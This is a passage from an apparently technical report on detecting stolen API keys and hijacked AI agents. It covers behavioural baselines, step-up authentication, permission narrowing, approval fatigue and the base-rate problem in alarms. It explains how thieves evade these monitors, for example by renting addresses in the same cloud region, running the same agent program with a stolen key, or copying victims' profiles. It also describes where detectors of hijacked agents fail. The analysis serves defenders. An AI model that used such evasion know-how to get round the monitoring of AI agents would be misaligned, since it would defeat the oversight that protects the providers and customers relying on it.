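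The more a client's request volume varies, the more requests a thief can add unnoticed. Suppose the nightly job sends an average of 1,000 requests a night with a standard deviation of 50, and the coding agent sends an average of 1,000 a day with a standard deviation of 900. If the service raises an alert when volume is more than three standard deviations above the mean, a thief could add up to 150 requests on an average night for the job, and up to 2,700 on an average day for the agent, without triggering it. A lower threshold for the agent would catch smaller thefts, but it would also flag the developer's busy days.

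An agent can also change permanently. This is a form of concept drift, a change over time in the relationship that a statistical model has learned, here between a client's behaviour and its identity. People drift slowly as they change jobs or move house, but an agent can drift overnight when its developer switches to a newer model that plans differently, uses other tools or splits the work among more copies. If a vendor upgrades a popular coding tool, thousands of customers may depart from their baselines at once.

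None of these studies measured a model upgrade, but Canale simulated ordinary changes at a company: a new service, a reorganisation and a holiday. False alerts from the baselines rose from 317 to 393 a day. In a separate test on real malware files, the system kept ranking malicious files above harmless ones almost perfectly for eleven months, but a threshold set for a 0.1% false-alarm rate produced a rate of 0.62% in one of those months. A service that checks only how well its scores rank attacks could therefore miss drift until users complain about the alarms.

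### When an address tells the service nothing

The risk score formula divides an address's share of everyone's traffic by its share of this client's traffic. Suppose a cloud provider has 1,000 addresses in one region, and each carries about 0.1% of all customers' traffic. The nightly job always uses the same address, so the service assigns that address 99% of the job's traffic and spreads the remaining 1% over the other 999 in case the job moves. The coding agent runs on whichever server is free, so its key is used from all 1,000 addresses about equally often.

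| Client and address | Share of everyone's traffic | Share of this client's traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly job, usual address | 0.1% | 99% | 0.001 |
| Nightly job, any other address | 0.1% | 0.001% | 100 |
| Coding agent, any address | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 |

A new address scores about 100,000 times as high as the usual one for the job, but every address has a ratio of 1 for the agent, so the address doesn't help distinguish the owner from a thief. Longer observation wouldn't help, because the baseline already describes the agent's behaviour perfectly, and that behaviour is the same as everyone else's.

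The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this. It is the average logarithm of the inverted ratio over the client's own requests, and it is nearly ten bits for the job and zero for the agent. Other equally common features have the same problem. If most customers use the same software library and send requests around the clock, the ratios for the library and the hour are also near 1, and so is the product of the ratios.

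The address can still help at a coarser level. If the agent's key appears on a home internet connection, the ratio will be high, because the key never uses home connections and many other customers do. But a thief can avoid this by renting a server in the same cloud region. The service may then even count the rented address as evidence that the request is legitimate, which lowers the thief's score. For example, if only a tenth of all customers' traffic comes from the region, each address has 0.01% of everyone's traffic and 0.1% of the agent's, so the ratio is 0.1.

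Canale observed a similar effect with software. The simulated company used a detector that gives less weight to signals that occur often, and one of its signals was a program running for the first time. With no new harmless software, the detector found 70% of attacks that used new malicious programs. This fell to 5% when staff installed 300 new harmless programs a day, because first runs had become so common that the detector gave them little weight.

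Agents may also be hard to distinguish from other software by behaviour. Canale and Soulis argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service unrelated to AI. Both keep a connection open and run commands, as do many ordinary development tools. The researchers tested this on one Windows computer with 12 artificial agents, 3 other AI components and 9 harmless workloads, and repeated each test five times. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin. A detector that also identified the remote service flagged no twins and found each agent in most of the runs.

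That experiment tested whether an agent is present, not whether the right person controls it. Detecting a stolen key is probably harder, because the thief can run the same agent program as the key's owner and connect it to the same AI service. Identifying the service separated agents from their twins, but it would not then separate the thief from the owner.

### Histories that are too short or not clean

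New employees have no history either, so services have ways to score them. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* blends a user's own baseline with the average for the user's group, such as everyone in the same role:

blended baseline = [n / (n + κ)] × own baseline + [κ / (n + κ)] × group baseline

Here n is the amount of history the user has, and κ (kappa) is the amount at which that history counts as much as the group's baseline. In the study's experiment, n was measured in days and κ was 3. A user with no history gets the group's baseline. After three days the user's own history has half the weight, and after 14 days it has 82%.

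An employee or a nightly job passes through this stage once, but a copy of an agent that exists for twenty minutes never leaves it. If the service treats each copy as a separate client, n stays at zero and the formula always returns the group average. To keep a new employee's first week from looking like an attack, the framework also switches off its checks for new devices and addresses until a user has some minimum history, so those checks would never switch on for the short-lived copies.

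Agents that run only briefly are also easy to miss. The detector that Canale and Soulis built takes a snapshot of a computer every hour. It detected an agent that ran intermittently in about one scan in three, and it missed agents that started and finished between scans. For some AI services, it could identify the remote end of a connection only for one to five minutes, while the computer still had the service's name stored. An endpoint that logs every request wouldn't miss any, but it would still have to work out which requests belong together.

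A behavioural baseline also assumes that the client's history contains no intruder activity. To keep such activity out, the logon framework sets flagged events aside until an expert has reviewed them. This works for an employee with one odd login a month. For an agent whose tasks keep changing, many flagged events will be legitimate, and the baseline needs them to learn the agent's normal range of behaviour. If the experts fall behind, the baseline stays too narrow and the system flags even more events. Review also doesn't exclude the activity of an attacker whom the system never flagged.

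### Copying the owner's behaviour

*Impersonation-as-a-Service* (Campobasso and Allodi, 2020) states that risk-based authentication relies on attackers being unable to recreate victims' profiles systematically, unless they already control the victim's computer. It describes an invite-only Russian criminal marketplace that exploited this exception, offering the profiles of more than 260,000 internet users. Malware on the victims' computers collected passwords, cookies and the details websites use to recognise a browser. Buyers also received software that presented the stolen profile to a website, so that the login looked like the owner's.

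A person's browser profile is distinctive but goes out of date when the person installs updates, changes a password or travels, which should protect people against old stolen copies. However, the malware stayed on the victims' computers, so the sellers could update the profiles automatically. Attackers can also get a single snapshot of a profile through a fake login page. Campobasso and Allodi cite earlier research in which attacks with profile details from such pages were 40 times as likely to succeed as attacks with leaked passwords alone.

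The marketplace study didn't test how many logins got past a risk score. *Know Your Cybercriminal* (2023), which measured sales on the same market, cites a separate study that tried similar copying techniques and found authentication services vulnerable to them. For a service with human users, this probably matters most for valuable accounts, since most attackers still use only passwords.

Automated clients have different weak points from human users. An attacker who finds the nightly job's key in a leaked file doesn't know the job's schedule or the usual wording of its requests, and can't easily send requests from its server. Timing alone offers little protection once the attacker learns the schedule. Bollinger and colleagues listed possible signs of AI systems operating outside human control, and gave activity at a non-human pace a low value because it is easy to mimic. A fixed network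 address is harder to copy, unless the attacker has broken into the server where the key is stored.

If the client is a coding agent, the thief may not need to steal a profile. Anyone can install a popular coding agent, and with the stolen key it will send requests in the same format as the owner's copy, start the same kinds of tool and pause for the same reasons. The requests would still differ in details of the owner's work, such as file and project names. A provider could compare those details, but it would have to examine the content of customers' requests, and an innocent new project would look much like a theft.

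### The five clients compared

These are judgements about typical cases, and a particular client may do better or worse.

| Premise | Employee | Nightly job | Company gateway | Coding agent | Short-lived team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One actor per credential | Mostly, unless agents share the login | Yes, if the job has its own key | No | Often, but the developer may share the credential | No |
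| Steady behaviour | Fairly | Very | Total volume only | No | No |
| Different from other clients | Yes | Yes, with a fixed address | Partly, through the company's own network | Little, on a shared cloud | Little, on a shared cloud |
| Enough clean history | After several logins | After a few weeks | Plenty, but misuse can hide in it | Plenty, but much of it soon out of date | No |
| Hard to copy | Yes, unless the attacker has the profile | Address hard, timing easy | Hard from outside, easy for staff | Easy with the same tool and cloud | Easy with the same tool and cloud |

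The nightly job suits a behavioural baseline best, better than the employee for whom engineers designed the method. The gateway could become much more suitable if it passed on a separate identifier for each member of staff, because the provider would no longer have to treat thousands of people as one client. The provider would then have to trust the gateway to report the identifiers correctly.

### What happened on real login records

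Both November 2026 studies that scored baselines against known attacks also used the Los Alamos records, and the results were poor. These records contain real intrusions by a red team, a group that attacks a network with its owner's permission to test the defences.

*Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* used the first 30 days of records and left out computer accounts. It therefore did not test machine credentials directly, though some of the user accounts probably ran scripts. The sample had 16 million events from 1,231 users. It included every account the red team had used but only a tenth of the others, which makes attacks look more common than they were. The system compared each user's activity on each day with the previous 14 days and with similar users. It then scored the day with an isolation forest, which finds records that a few random splits of the data can separate from the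 rest. The test covered 13,102 user-days, of which 60 contained red-team activity.

The researchers compared the full system with simpler versions. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack day scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary day, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column counts the attack days among the 160 alerts, which are the ten highest scores from each day.

| Method | AUC | Attack days found, out of 60 |
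|---|---|---|
| Number of new destinations only | 0.76 | 3 |
| Isolation forest on activity counts only | 0.76 | 11 |
| Full system | 0.73 | 7 |
| Full system without comparison with similar users | 0.77 | 5 |
| Full system without new and rare values | 0.73 | 11 |

The full system's seven hits give a detection rate of 12% at a false-alarm rate of about 1.2%. Counting each account's activity, without checking whether any address or destination was new to it, worked better. The researchers call the result negative and suggest that a few malicious logins may have been hidden among a day of ordinary work. They also added artificial attacks to the records. Noisy attacks, such as rapid password guessing, were easy to separate from ordinary days, with an AUC of at least 0.97. The AUC was 0.70 for the quiet use of a stolen credential from one or two new computers, the case closest to account takeover.

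Canale ran the simulated company's baselines on the full 58 days of Los Alamos records, with a week for training. They found 37% of 169 red-team cases but raised 32,000 false alerts a day. When limited to 100 false alerts a day, they found none. Canale attributes this to legitimate users constantly logging in to machines they had never used before, which made the red team's logins look normal. If that is right, rotating addresses cause the same problem, and it existed on networks before AI agents. But the records contain little besides the user, the two computers and the type of login, so a service that records more about each login might do better.

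### Repairs and what they cost

**Peer groups.** A service can compare a client with similar clients as well as with its own past. This gives a new client a baseline immediately, and a shared change such as a software upgrade no longer makes every client look unusual. The logon framework calculates a score by subtracting the group's median from the client's value and dividing by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of members from that median. The constant puts the score on the same scale as standard deviations for bell-shaped data. If a group of scripts has a median of 200 requests an hour and a typical distance of 50, a script that sends 600 scores 5.4, which is very unusual. In a group of coding agents with the same median but a typical distance of 180, an agent that sends 600 scores only 1.5.

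In the Los Alamos test, adding peer comparison raised the number of attack days found from five to seven but lowered the AUC. The records contained no job roles, so the researchers formed the peer groups from the activity itself. A company with recorded job roles might get better results. Canale did not test peer groups.

Software can also be compared with its peers. *ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) learns a shared profile for all processes with the same name, and likewise for files at the same path and connections on the same port. A program that normally only prints files looks suspicious if it starts to behave like a web server. The paper reports that this method detected attacks better than six earlier systems on public data. A shared profile suits programs with a narrow job, but all copies of a coding agent may share a name while legitimately behaving like dozens of other programs.

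A peer group makes evasion easier because an attacker only has to resemble one of its members. Suppose the service gives 50 nightly jobs a shared baseline, and each job uses its own address in the cloud region from the earlier example. Under its own baseline, a job's key has a ratio of 100 when it appears from a neighbouring job's address. In the shared baseline, that address has 2% of the traffic, so the ratio falls to 0.05. An intruder on one of the 50 machines could therefore use the keys of the other 49 without looking unusual. An attacker who controls many members can also change the group's baseline.

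A service could keep a separate baseline for each type of task, since an agent may be erratic overall but fairly steady within one type. Canale's hourly baselines show how much a good split can help. Comparing each hour with the same hour on other days improved detection and removed the false alerts. The service can read the hour from its own clock, but it usually has to learn the task from the client, and a thief would name the type that allows the most, such as "general development". The service could check the agent against permissions declared for the task, but that would not compare it with past behaviour.

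Dividing the history also makes each part shorter. An agent that completes 300 tasks in two weeks has a reasonable record, but if those tasks fall into 30 types, the average type has only ten examples. When Canale's system had fewer than five examples for a given hour, it used broader records. It tried the same service's other hours first, then that service's other tables of data, and finally other services that read the same table. This fallback keeps the score usable, but more of what a thief might do will look normal when compared with the broader record.

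If a customer announces that its agents will switch to a new model on Friday, the provider can discard the old baseline and start again. This prevents a flood of false alarms, but until the new baseline has formed, the provider can't distinguish a thief's activity from the effects of the upgrade. With a 14-day window and monthly upgrades, the baseline would be incomplete almost half the time. With weekly upgrades, it would never be complete. A shorter window reduces the gap but leaves less data to learn from. In the Los Alamos test, the full system found five attack days with a 7-day window, seven with 14 days and nine with 21. However, the AUC fell as the window grew, and the numbers are too small to establish whether longer windows work better.

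An attacker who can announce a change from the stolen account can erase the record that would have exposed them, so the provider should at least require a different credential for the announcement. Alternatively, the provider can detect changes automatically. The logon framework does this by comparing the distribution of scores between periods and prompting a review when it shifts, but somebody still has to decide whether an upgrade or an attack caused the shift.

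When an agent switches to a new model, the provider can relearn its request volumes and sequences but keep the record of its networks and destinations, which loses less information than a full reset. The new model may change how many requests the agent sends and in what order, but it should not move the agent to another company's network. The record is worth keeping for a gateway or an agent on the customer's own servers, but it contained little information even before the upgrade if the agent runs on a shared cloud and its tasks take it to new destinations every week.

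## Extra proof when no person is present

Risk scores are often wrong even for human users. Step-up authentication makes these errors tolerable, because a client that supplies the extra proof can continue as normal.

Two-factor login requires a second proof every time, whatever the score. *More Than Just Good Passwords?* (Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono, 2020) places it at one end of a range. A service with a strict enough threshold challenges everybody, which to the user is two-factor login, and one with a lax enough threshold challenges nobody. Unlike a step-up, plain blocking gives the client no chance to correct a wrong score. Continuous authentication, or session monitoring, keeps checking for signs of fraud after the login. If it finds any, NIST recommends making the user authenticate again, ending the session or alerting support staff, so it can also lead to a step-up.

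If LinkedIn blocked every login its model flagged, it would turn away legitimate users one time in ten. With a step-up, those users only have to enter a code. In the lab study by Wiefling and colleagues, a login took 59 seconds on average with an emailed code and roughly ten without, so asking for a code on one in ten legitimate logins would add about five seconds to the average. The model flagged 77% of compromised accounts. If the code stopped 96% of the attackers on those accounts, LinkedIn would prevent about 74% of takeovers.

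### How well challenges work on people

The 96% comes from Google. In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (2019), Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues matched lists of stolen credentials with Google's login records from spring 2018. They found 300,000 challenges to bots, 50,867 to phishers (who trick people into revealing passwords) and 453 to attackers targeting particular victims. The table gives the share of challenges that each kind of attacker failed, skipped or abandoned. The last column gives the share passed by users on an unfamiliar device and network, who were mostly legitimate but may have included a few thieves.

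| Challenge | Bots stopped | Phishers stopped | Targeted attackers stopped | Users who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a prompt on a phone | 100% | 99% | 90% | 38% |
| Enter a code from a text message | 100% | 96% | 76% | 62% |
| Enter a code sent to a backup email address | 100% | 92% | Too few cases | 5% |
| Name the backup email address | 73% | 68% | 79% | 66% |
| Name the phone number on file | 100% | 26% | 50% | 65% |
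| Name the last login location | 100% | 10% | Too few cases | 77% |

The location question was the easiest for users but stopped the fewest phishers, because a fake login page can ask the same question. The researchers think prompts did better than text messages because a prompt shows the device and location of whoever is logging in, so the owner can notice it is someone else. The results for bots may be too favourable, since some bots only test whether a password works and never try to pass the challenge. The results for targeted attackers on the two knowledge questions come from very few cases.

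Across all challenges, Google's system blocked more than 99.99% of hijacking attempts by bots and 92% of attacks that began with phishing. A phisher who got in once faced no challenge on later visits.

Legitimate users often lost more than a minute. Only 48% of challenged logins succeeded in the same session, compared with 90% of logins that required only a password. Within a week, 97% of challenged users had logged in, perhaps often by returning to a familiar device. Google (2019) reported that 38% of users in one experiment did not have their phone with them when challenged. A step-up therefore causes most people little trouble but occasionally causes serious difficulty, for example for a traveller who has lost a phone.

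Wiefling and colleagues studied how 65 people felt about these interruptions. Participants used a file-storage website for seven tasks, on three devices in two rooms. One group had to enter an emailed code at every login, another only on new devices, a third only in a new location, and a fourth never. The median score on a standard 0-to-100 usability scale was 76 for two-factor login and above 80 for the other three methods. Participants considered both risk-based versions about as secure as two-factor login and more secure than a password alone. The study measured opinions rather than actual security, and all participants were aged 19 to 33.

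### What US guidelines allow a risk score to do

The current US federal guidance, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), allows a service to respond to fraud signals with additional checks. The service must assess whether the signals work and whether they harm users. But a low risk score never replaces an authentication factor. If an agency requires two factors, it has to ask for both even when the device, place and time are familiar.

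That makes the federal rules stricter than many websites, which ask only for a password when the score is low. The guidelines also forbid sending authentication codes by email, partly because a thief may need only a password to open the mailbox. The emailed codes in the usability study would therefore not qualify as a second factor.

Temoshok and colleagues give a login from an unexpected block of IP addresses, such as a cloud service's, as an example of a warning sign. That sign makes sense for an employee who normally works from home, but automated clients usually run from cloud addresses. According to NIST's *Change Log*, the previous revision took a broader title so that later revisions could cover authentication between machines, but the current one still doesn't explicitly do so.

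### How a program learns that it needs more proof

A program needs a standard way to learn that its credential is too weak for a request. Bertocci and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol*, provide one for OAuth, the family of standards through which applications obtain access tokens. The standard is also known as RFC 9470. Suppose a purchasing application tries to place an unusually large order:

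1. The application sends the order to the shop's server with its access token.
2. The server refuses and returns the error code "insufficient_user_authentication". It adds the acceptable login methods (a field called acr_values), the maximum number of seconds since the user last logged in (max_age), or both.
3. The application sends the user's browser to the authorisation server, which issues tokens, and passes on these requirements.
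4. The user logs in as required, and the authorisation server issues a new token that records how and when.
5. The application sends the order again with the new token.
6. The shop's server checks the record and accepts the order.

The standard leaves the shop to decide when an order is risky enough to require extra proof. If the authorisation server can't meet the required login method, it should return an error instead of another inadequate token, so that the application doesn't keep trying.

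Steps 3 and 4 need a person. Under the standard, the max_age seconds run from an "active authentication event", in which a user responds to a prompt. A program can often renew its token without help, but the new token keeps the time of the user's original login. If the shop requires a login within the last five seconds, a program running alone receives that requirement but can't meet it.

### The job at 3 a.m.

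The shop's nightly email job normally starts at 2 a.m. on one server. If an engineer moves it to a new server, where it starts at 3 a.m., the new address and hour push the risk score past the threshold. The provider could text a code to the engineer, but the engineer is asleep. The job could instead calculate its own codes from a secret stored on the server, but a thief who copies the API key from that server would probably copy the secret too.

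Without the step-up, the provider can only admit or refuse the job. This changes which scores justify action. In the earlier bank example, it was worth challenging any login with at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an attack. Suppose misuse of the shop's key costs $2,000, as a takeover did there, and a missed night of summaries costs $50. If p is the probability of an attack, refusal is cheaper on average only when

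p × $2,000 > (1 − p) × $50

which means that p must exceed 2.4%, or about 1 in 41. The provider should then admit every request with a probability between 0.01% and 2.4%, although it would have challenged a person at the same level of risk. A score that was accurate enough to decide when to ask for a code may be far too inaccurate to decide when to shut a customer out.

### Six substitutes

Other responses can fill part of the gap between admitting a client and refusing it. The table's entries are judgements based on how each response works, not measurements. The last column assumes that the thief controls the machine the client runs on, which is harder to defend against than the theft of a key from a leaked file.

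| Response | What it proves | Delay | Cost to a legitimate customer | Does the thief pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page a responsible person | That this person believes the request is genuine | Minutes to hours | A disturbed night and a late job | Only if the person is fooled |
| Demand a fresh short-lived credential | That the client can still obtain one from its issuer | Usually seconds or less | Some work to set up | Yes |
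| Narrow the permissions | Nothing | None | Some functions stop working | Yes, but with less access |
| Slow the requests | Nothing | Depends on the limit | Late results | Yes, but slowly |
| Hold a sensitive action for approval | That an approver accepts this action | Minutes to hours | One action waits | Only if the approver is fooled |
| Verify the account owner's identity | Who is responsible for the account | Minutes to days | Personal documents and perhaps an interruption | Usually, if the owner is genuine |

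Paging the person on call is the closest equivalent of a phone prompt. The provider needs a contact that the customer registered in advance, and it must not be possible to change that contact with the job's own key. The person on call may not know that a colleague moved the job, so the message should identify the key and describe what has changed. Even a low error rate can cause frequent false alarms. If a company runs 200 jobs a night and the provider wrongly flags 0.5% of them, the company gets an average of one false page a night.

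The provider can reject the old token and require a new one from an issuer, such as the company's own identity system, that recognises the job's server. This stops a thief who has only a copy of the old credential, provided the issuer checks the server itself. If the issuer accepts the stolen API key as sufficient proof, the thief can get a new token too. A thief who has broken into the server can also request one, just as the job would. Services save second factors for risky logins because they take up people's time, but a program can fetch a token in a moment without bothering anyone, so there is little reason to require a new one only when a request looks suspicious.

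Slowing a client down gives somebody time to investigate. The nightly job finishes 1,000 emails in 17 minutes at one request a second, and in 2 hours and 47 minutes at one every ten seconds. If it starts at 3 a.m., the slower job still finishes before 6, and the shop may never notice. The same limit would make a coding agent nearly useless to a developer who is waiting for it, and would do little against an attacker who spreads requests over hundreds of accounts. Slowing works especially well for large files, since copying two terabytes takes about half an hour at one gigabyte a second but more than two days at ten megabytes a second.

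Holding one action disturbs the customer less than stopping the whole client. The nightly job could keep producing summaries while a request to create a new API key waits until morning. An internal research program could keep testing a model while a request to copy the model's weights to another network waits for a second employee to approve it. Holding single actions only works when the harmful ones are rare and recognisably dangerous. Holding any one question would not stop a distillation campaign, because the harm comes from thousands of ordinary questions.

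An identity check, such as asking the shop's owner for a passport, can confirm that a real person is responsible for the account, but not who sent the requests at 3 a.m. The owner could pass the check while a thief keeps using the stolen key, so the provider would still have to replace the key. The check is more useful against attackers who opened the account under a false identity, because they have to produce convincing documents or find someone who will.

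### Restricting a session after login

Of the six responses, only narrowing permissions has a detailed method in the literature. *Adaptive Authorization as a Second Line of Defense* (Alnour, Nuseibeh and colleagues, 2026) starts from the risk that remains after a successful login. Somebody may have stolen the session or fooled the fingerprint reader, and the service can't tell. The service can limit the damage by restricting what the session may do, but the restrictions affect the legitimate user just as much.

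The remaining risk is the likelihood of an attack after authentication multiplied by its impact. To calculate the impact, the researchers add up a product for every asset that the session can reach, such as a patient's diagnosis:

impact = sum of (weight of the asset × sensitivity × exposure)

Exposure is 0.25 if the session can only read the asset, 0.5 if it can add entries, 0.75 if it can change them and 1 if it can delete them. In one hospital scenario, the diagnosis has a weight of 0.15 and a sensitivity of 0.9, so it adds 0.135 to the impact if the session has full rights and 0.034 if the session can only read it.

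The method also assigns penalties for lost functions. An administrator sorts operations into must-have, nice-to-have and optional, with weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Disabling an operation carries a penalty equal to its full weight, while tightening the rights on its assets carries at most three-quarters of that. The total penalty ranges from 0, when everything works, to 1, when nothing does. The software may never disable a must-have operation. For each level of remaining risk, it searches for the configuration with the lowest penalty, and the administrator chooses among the results.

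In the scenario with the diagnosis, a doctor logs in from a café with a smartcard and a fingerprint:

| Configuration | Remaining risk | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 0.206 | 0 |
| Tighter rights, all seven operations available | 0.156 | 0.088 |
| One optional operation disabled | 0.145 | 0.130 |
| Only the two must-have operations available | 0.025 | 0.856 |

Removing the first quarter of the risk adds little penalty, because the doctor rarely needs to delete records from a café, but removing the last part adds a lot. The method was tested on six scenarios from hospitals and industrial control systems. It found better combinations of risk and penalty than a fixed least-privilege policy in all six, and better ones than a policy with preset risk tiers in five.

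This comparison favours the new method, because it searches for low values of the same two measures the researchers use to judge all the policies. The likelihoods and sensitivities come from the literature and expert judgement. The researchers did not simulate attacks, and no independent hospital or industry experts reviewed the recommended restrictions. The results therefore show that the software finds good solutions to the model, but they do not show whether it would have contained a real intruder.

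The proposal is useful for an unattended client because the recommended restrictions depend on the context and not on the individual session, so an administrator can approve them months in advance. The shop could decide today that if its key appears on an unknown server, the key may be used to summarise emails but not to create keys, read stored files or train models. If this happens at 3 a.m., the provider applies the rule without waking anyone, and the job still finishes because its script only summarises emails.

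A coding agent is harder to restrict this way because nobody can reliably list the operations its next task will need. Narrower permissions also leave an endpoint exposed if the thief wants the same function as the customer. The intruders who used a stolen API key for three weeks to attack other organisations needed little more than the ability to send text to a model, which is the one function the shop can't give up. Narrower permissions protect weights better, because most programs that use a model never need to copy the weight file.

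### When people approve everything

Paging and held actions work only if the person reads the request before approving it. People who get frequent requests learn to approve them without reading, since nearly all are harmless. If an approver sees 50 requests a day and one in 10,000 is malicious, the first malicious one arrives after about 200 working days. Practice does have benefits. At Google, people who always used two-factor login completed 88% of challenged logins in the same session, compared with 48% for step-ups. Doerfler and colleagues attribute this partly to habit, but a habit of responding quickly also helps an attacker.

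Alnour and colleagues describe a 2022 attack on Uber in which an attacker with a contractor's stolen password triggered one approval request after another until the contractor accepted. The attacker then reached other employees' accounts and gained higher permissions in internal tools. If a tired person has a 5% chance of accepting each request, the chance that they accept at least one is 64% after 20 requests but only 14% after three. Temoshok and colleagues therefore recommend limiting how many notifications a service sends between successful logins.

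The guidelines also no longer accept prompts that the user only has to approve, even if the user is told to compare two codes first. The user must now transfer a code from one device to the other, for example by typing the number on the login screen into a phone. Choosing the right number from a short list isn't enough, because the user could guess. In an attack like the one on Uber, the code would appear on the attacker's screen, so the contractor couldn't just tap a button to approve the login and stop the notifications. An attacker could still phone the contractor and read out the code, and the guidelines don't count the method as resistant to phishing.

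An unattended job has no login screen, but it could write an approval code to a log on its server. The engineer would have to copy the code from the log into an approval app. This step shows that the request came from that server and makes the engineer look at the right job. A thief who controls the server could also write a code there, so for a dangerous action the app could also require the engineer to type in a detail such as the destination of a file transfer.

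Developers won't carefully review 50 approval requests a day from a coding agent. Instead, a developer can approve a whole task in advance, with limits on which files the agent may change and how much it may spend. The system can then request individual approval only for the few actions that can't be undone.

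## Why rare attacks produce mostly false alarms

Every alarm causes some disruption, whether it wakes an engineer, holds up a job or shuts out a customer. Even if a detector catches 99% of attacks and flags only 0.1% of legitimate events, almost all of its alarms will be false when attacks are rare enough.

The 99% is the detector's detection rate, d, and the 0.1% is its false-alarm rate, f. Whoever receives an alarm needs to know something else, which is how likely it is to be an attack. This is the share of alarms that are true, or the precision. If a share π of all events are attacks, then πd of all events are attacks that raise an alarm, and (1 − π)f are legitimate events that raise one. Bayes' rule divides the true alarms by all alarms:

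share of alarms that are true = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

The odds form of the rule, on which the risk score is based, is easier to do in one's head:

odds that an alarm is true = (d / f) × [π / (1 − π)]

For this detector, d / f is 0.99 / 0.001, or 990, so an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 990. This is strong evidence, but it raises odds of one in a million to only about one in a thousand.

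### An endpoint and a weight store

The numbers in this table are illustrative. Both columns use the same detector.

| | Inference endpoint | Weight store |
|---|---|---|
| Events per day | 10 million sessions | 20,000 accesses |
| Attacks | 10 hijacked sessions a day | One attempted theft a year |
| True alarms | About 10 a day | About one a year |
| False alarms | About 10,000 a day | About 20 a day |
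| Share of alarms that are true | 0.1% | 0.014% |
| Review time at 15 minutes per alarm | 2,500 hours a day | 5 hours a day |

The endpoint would need more than 300 analysts, while the weight store needs one, even though a smaller share of the weight store's alarms are true. Its alarms are manageable because there are few of them, and because a year of an analyst's time costs little compared with the loss of a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train.

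Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would give the endpoint only one more true alarm every ten days. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million. The assumed false-alarm rate of 0.1% is already optimistic, since LinkedIn's model for human logins flagged legitimate events at a hundred times that rate.

### Axelsson's base-rate argument

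People tend to judge an alarm by the quality of the detector and forget how rare attacks are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates this with a small site that has a couple of dozen users and logs a million records a day. Axelsson assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so one record in 50,000 belonged to an attack. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be true. Attacks in the endpoint example are 20 times rarer than in Axelsson's.

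The published anomaly detectors that Axelsson compared with this requirement all had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high.

Axelsson also considered how people respond to false alarms. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most would lose faith in a device if half of its alarms were false. Nobody had run such experiments on intrusion detection, so applying the result there was an extrapolation. If it holds, analysts at the weight store may stop trusting its alarms even though there are few of them, and an analyst who has dismissed 7,000 false alarms in a row may dismiss the true one as well. The company could stage a fake theft every week or so to give analysts something to find and to check whether they are still looking.

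Researchers still test detectors on data in which attacks are common. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. One detector they trained had a respectable AUC of 0.88, but at a threshold that caught 77% of hijacked sessions, it also flagged 19% of the others. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, it would raise 12 false alarms for every true one. At 0.1%, only one alarm in 250 would be true.

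### Four further reasons for disappointment

In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why researchers had published so many network anomaly detectors while operators used so few. Their reasons include the serious consequences of errors, the variety of normal traffic, the difference between unusual and harmful activity, and poor test data. They were writing about networks open to all kinds of traffic, and a weight store is a different environment.

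A false alarm from an intrusion detector wastes an analyst's time, and a missed attack lets an attacker in, but how much each error matters depends on what is being protected. At a weight store, a missed theft is irreversible and a false alarm delays a colleague, so the company should accept many false alarms. At an inference endpoint, a false alarm may interrupt a paying customer's product, and the provider can usually still stop a hijacking it missed at first. The provider therefore has less reason to tolerate false alarms at the endpoint, where it also gets far more of them.

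Varied traffic is mainly a problem for inference endpoints, because customers write their own software and the provider doesn't control when they change it. The owner of a weight store decides which programs may read the files and can restrict them to a few standard ways of doing so. This makes the store much closer to the "closed world" in Sommer and Paxson's title, although researchers who keep inventing new experiments will make its traffic more varied again.

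A detector can report that an event is rare, but rarity alone doesn't show that the event is an attack. Abbasi and colleagues' detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of harmless sessions designed to resemble attacks. In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) took web requests that exploit software flaws and replaced the attack in each with a legitimate value. Jev, a commercial model that screens such requests, still passed 37% of the harmless copies on for closer review, apparently reacting in part to the shape of the request.

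A company can narrow this gap at a weight store by asking employees what their access was for and forbidding most dangerous actions. An endpoint's provider rarely knows what a customer meant to do. One expert whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed would avoid the problem by checking whether an AI agent's output is bad, instead of searching its technical traces for oddities. This works when an agent writes malware, but it doesn't help much when a thief uses a stolen key to write ordinary code.

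The weight store is worse off than the endpoint only in its test data. An endpoint's provider has millions of sessions a day and a steady supply of confirmed abuse, while a weight store has almost no known thefts. Its owner can therefore measure the false-alarm rate within weeks but can only guess at the detection rate. To show with 95% confidence that the detector catches at least 99% of thefts, a red team would have to stage about 300 varied thefts, and the detector would have to catch every one.

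Artificial attacks are imperfect substitutes for real ones. Abbasi and colleagues trained a text-based detector on one set of synthetic agent sessions. Its AUC was 0.999 on that set but 0.52, close to chance, on sessions from another benchmark. The synthetic sessions contained accidental giveaways, such as the string "2026", which appeared in 74% of the benign training sessions and 5% of the attacked ones. A company that tests its weight store only with thefts scripted by its own engineers could easily end up relying on a detector that has learned similar giveaways.

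### Two signals instead of one

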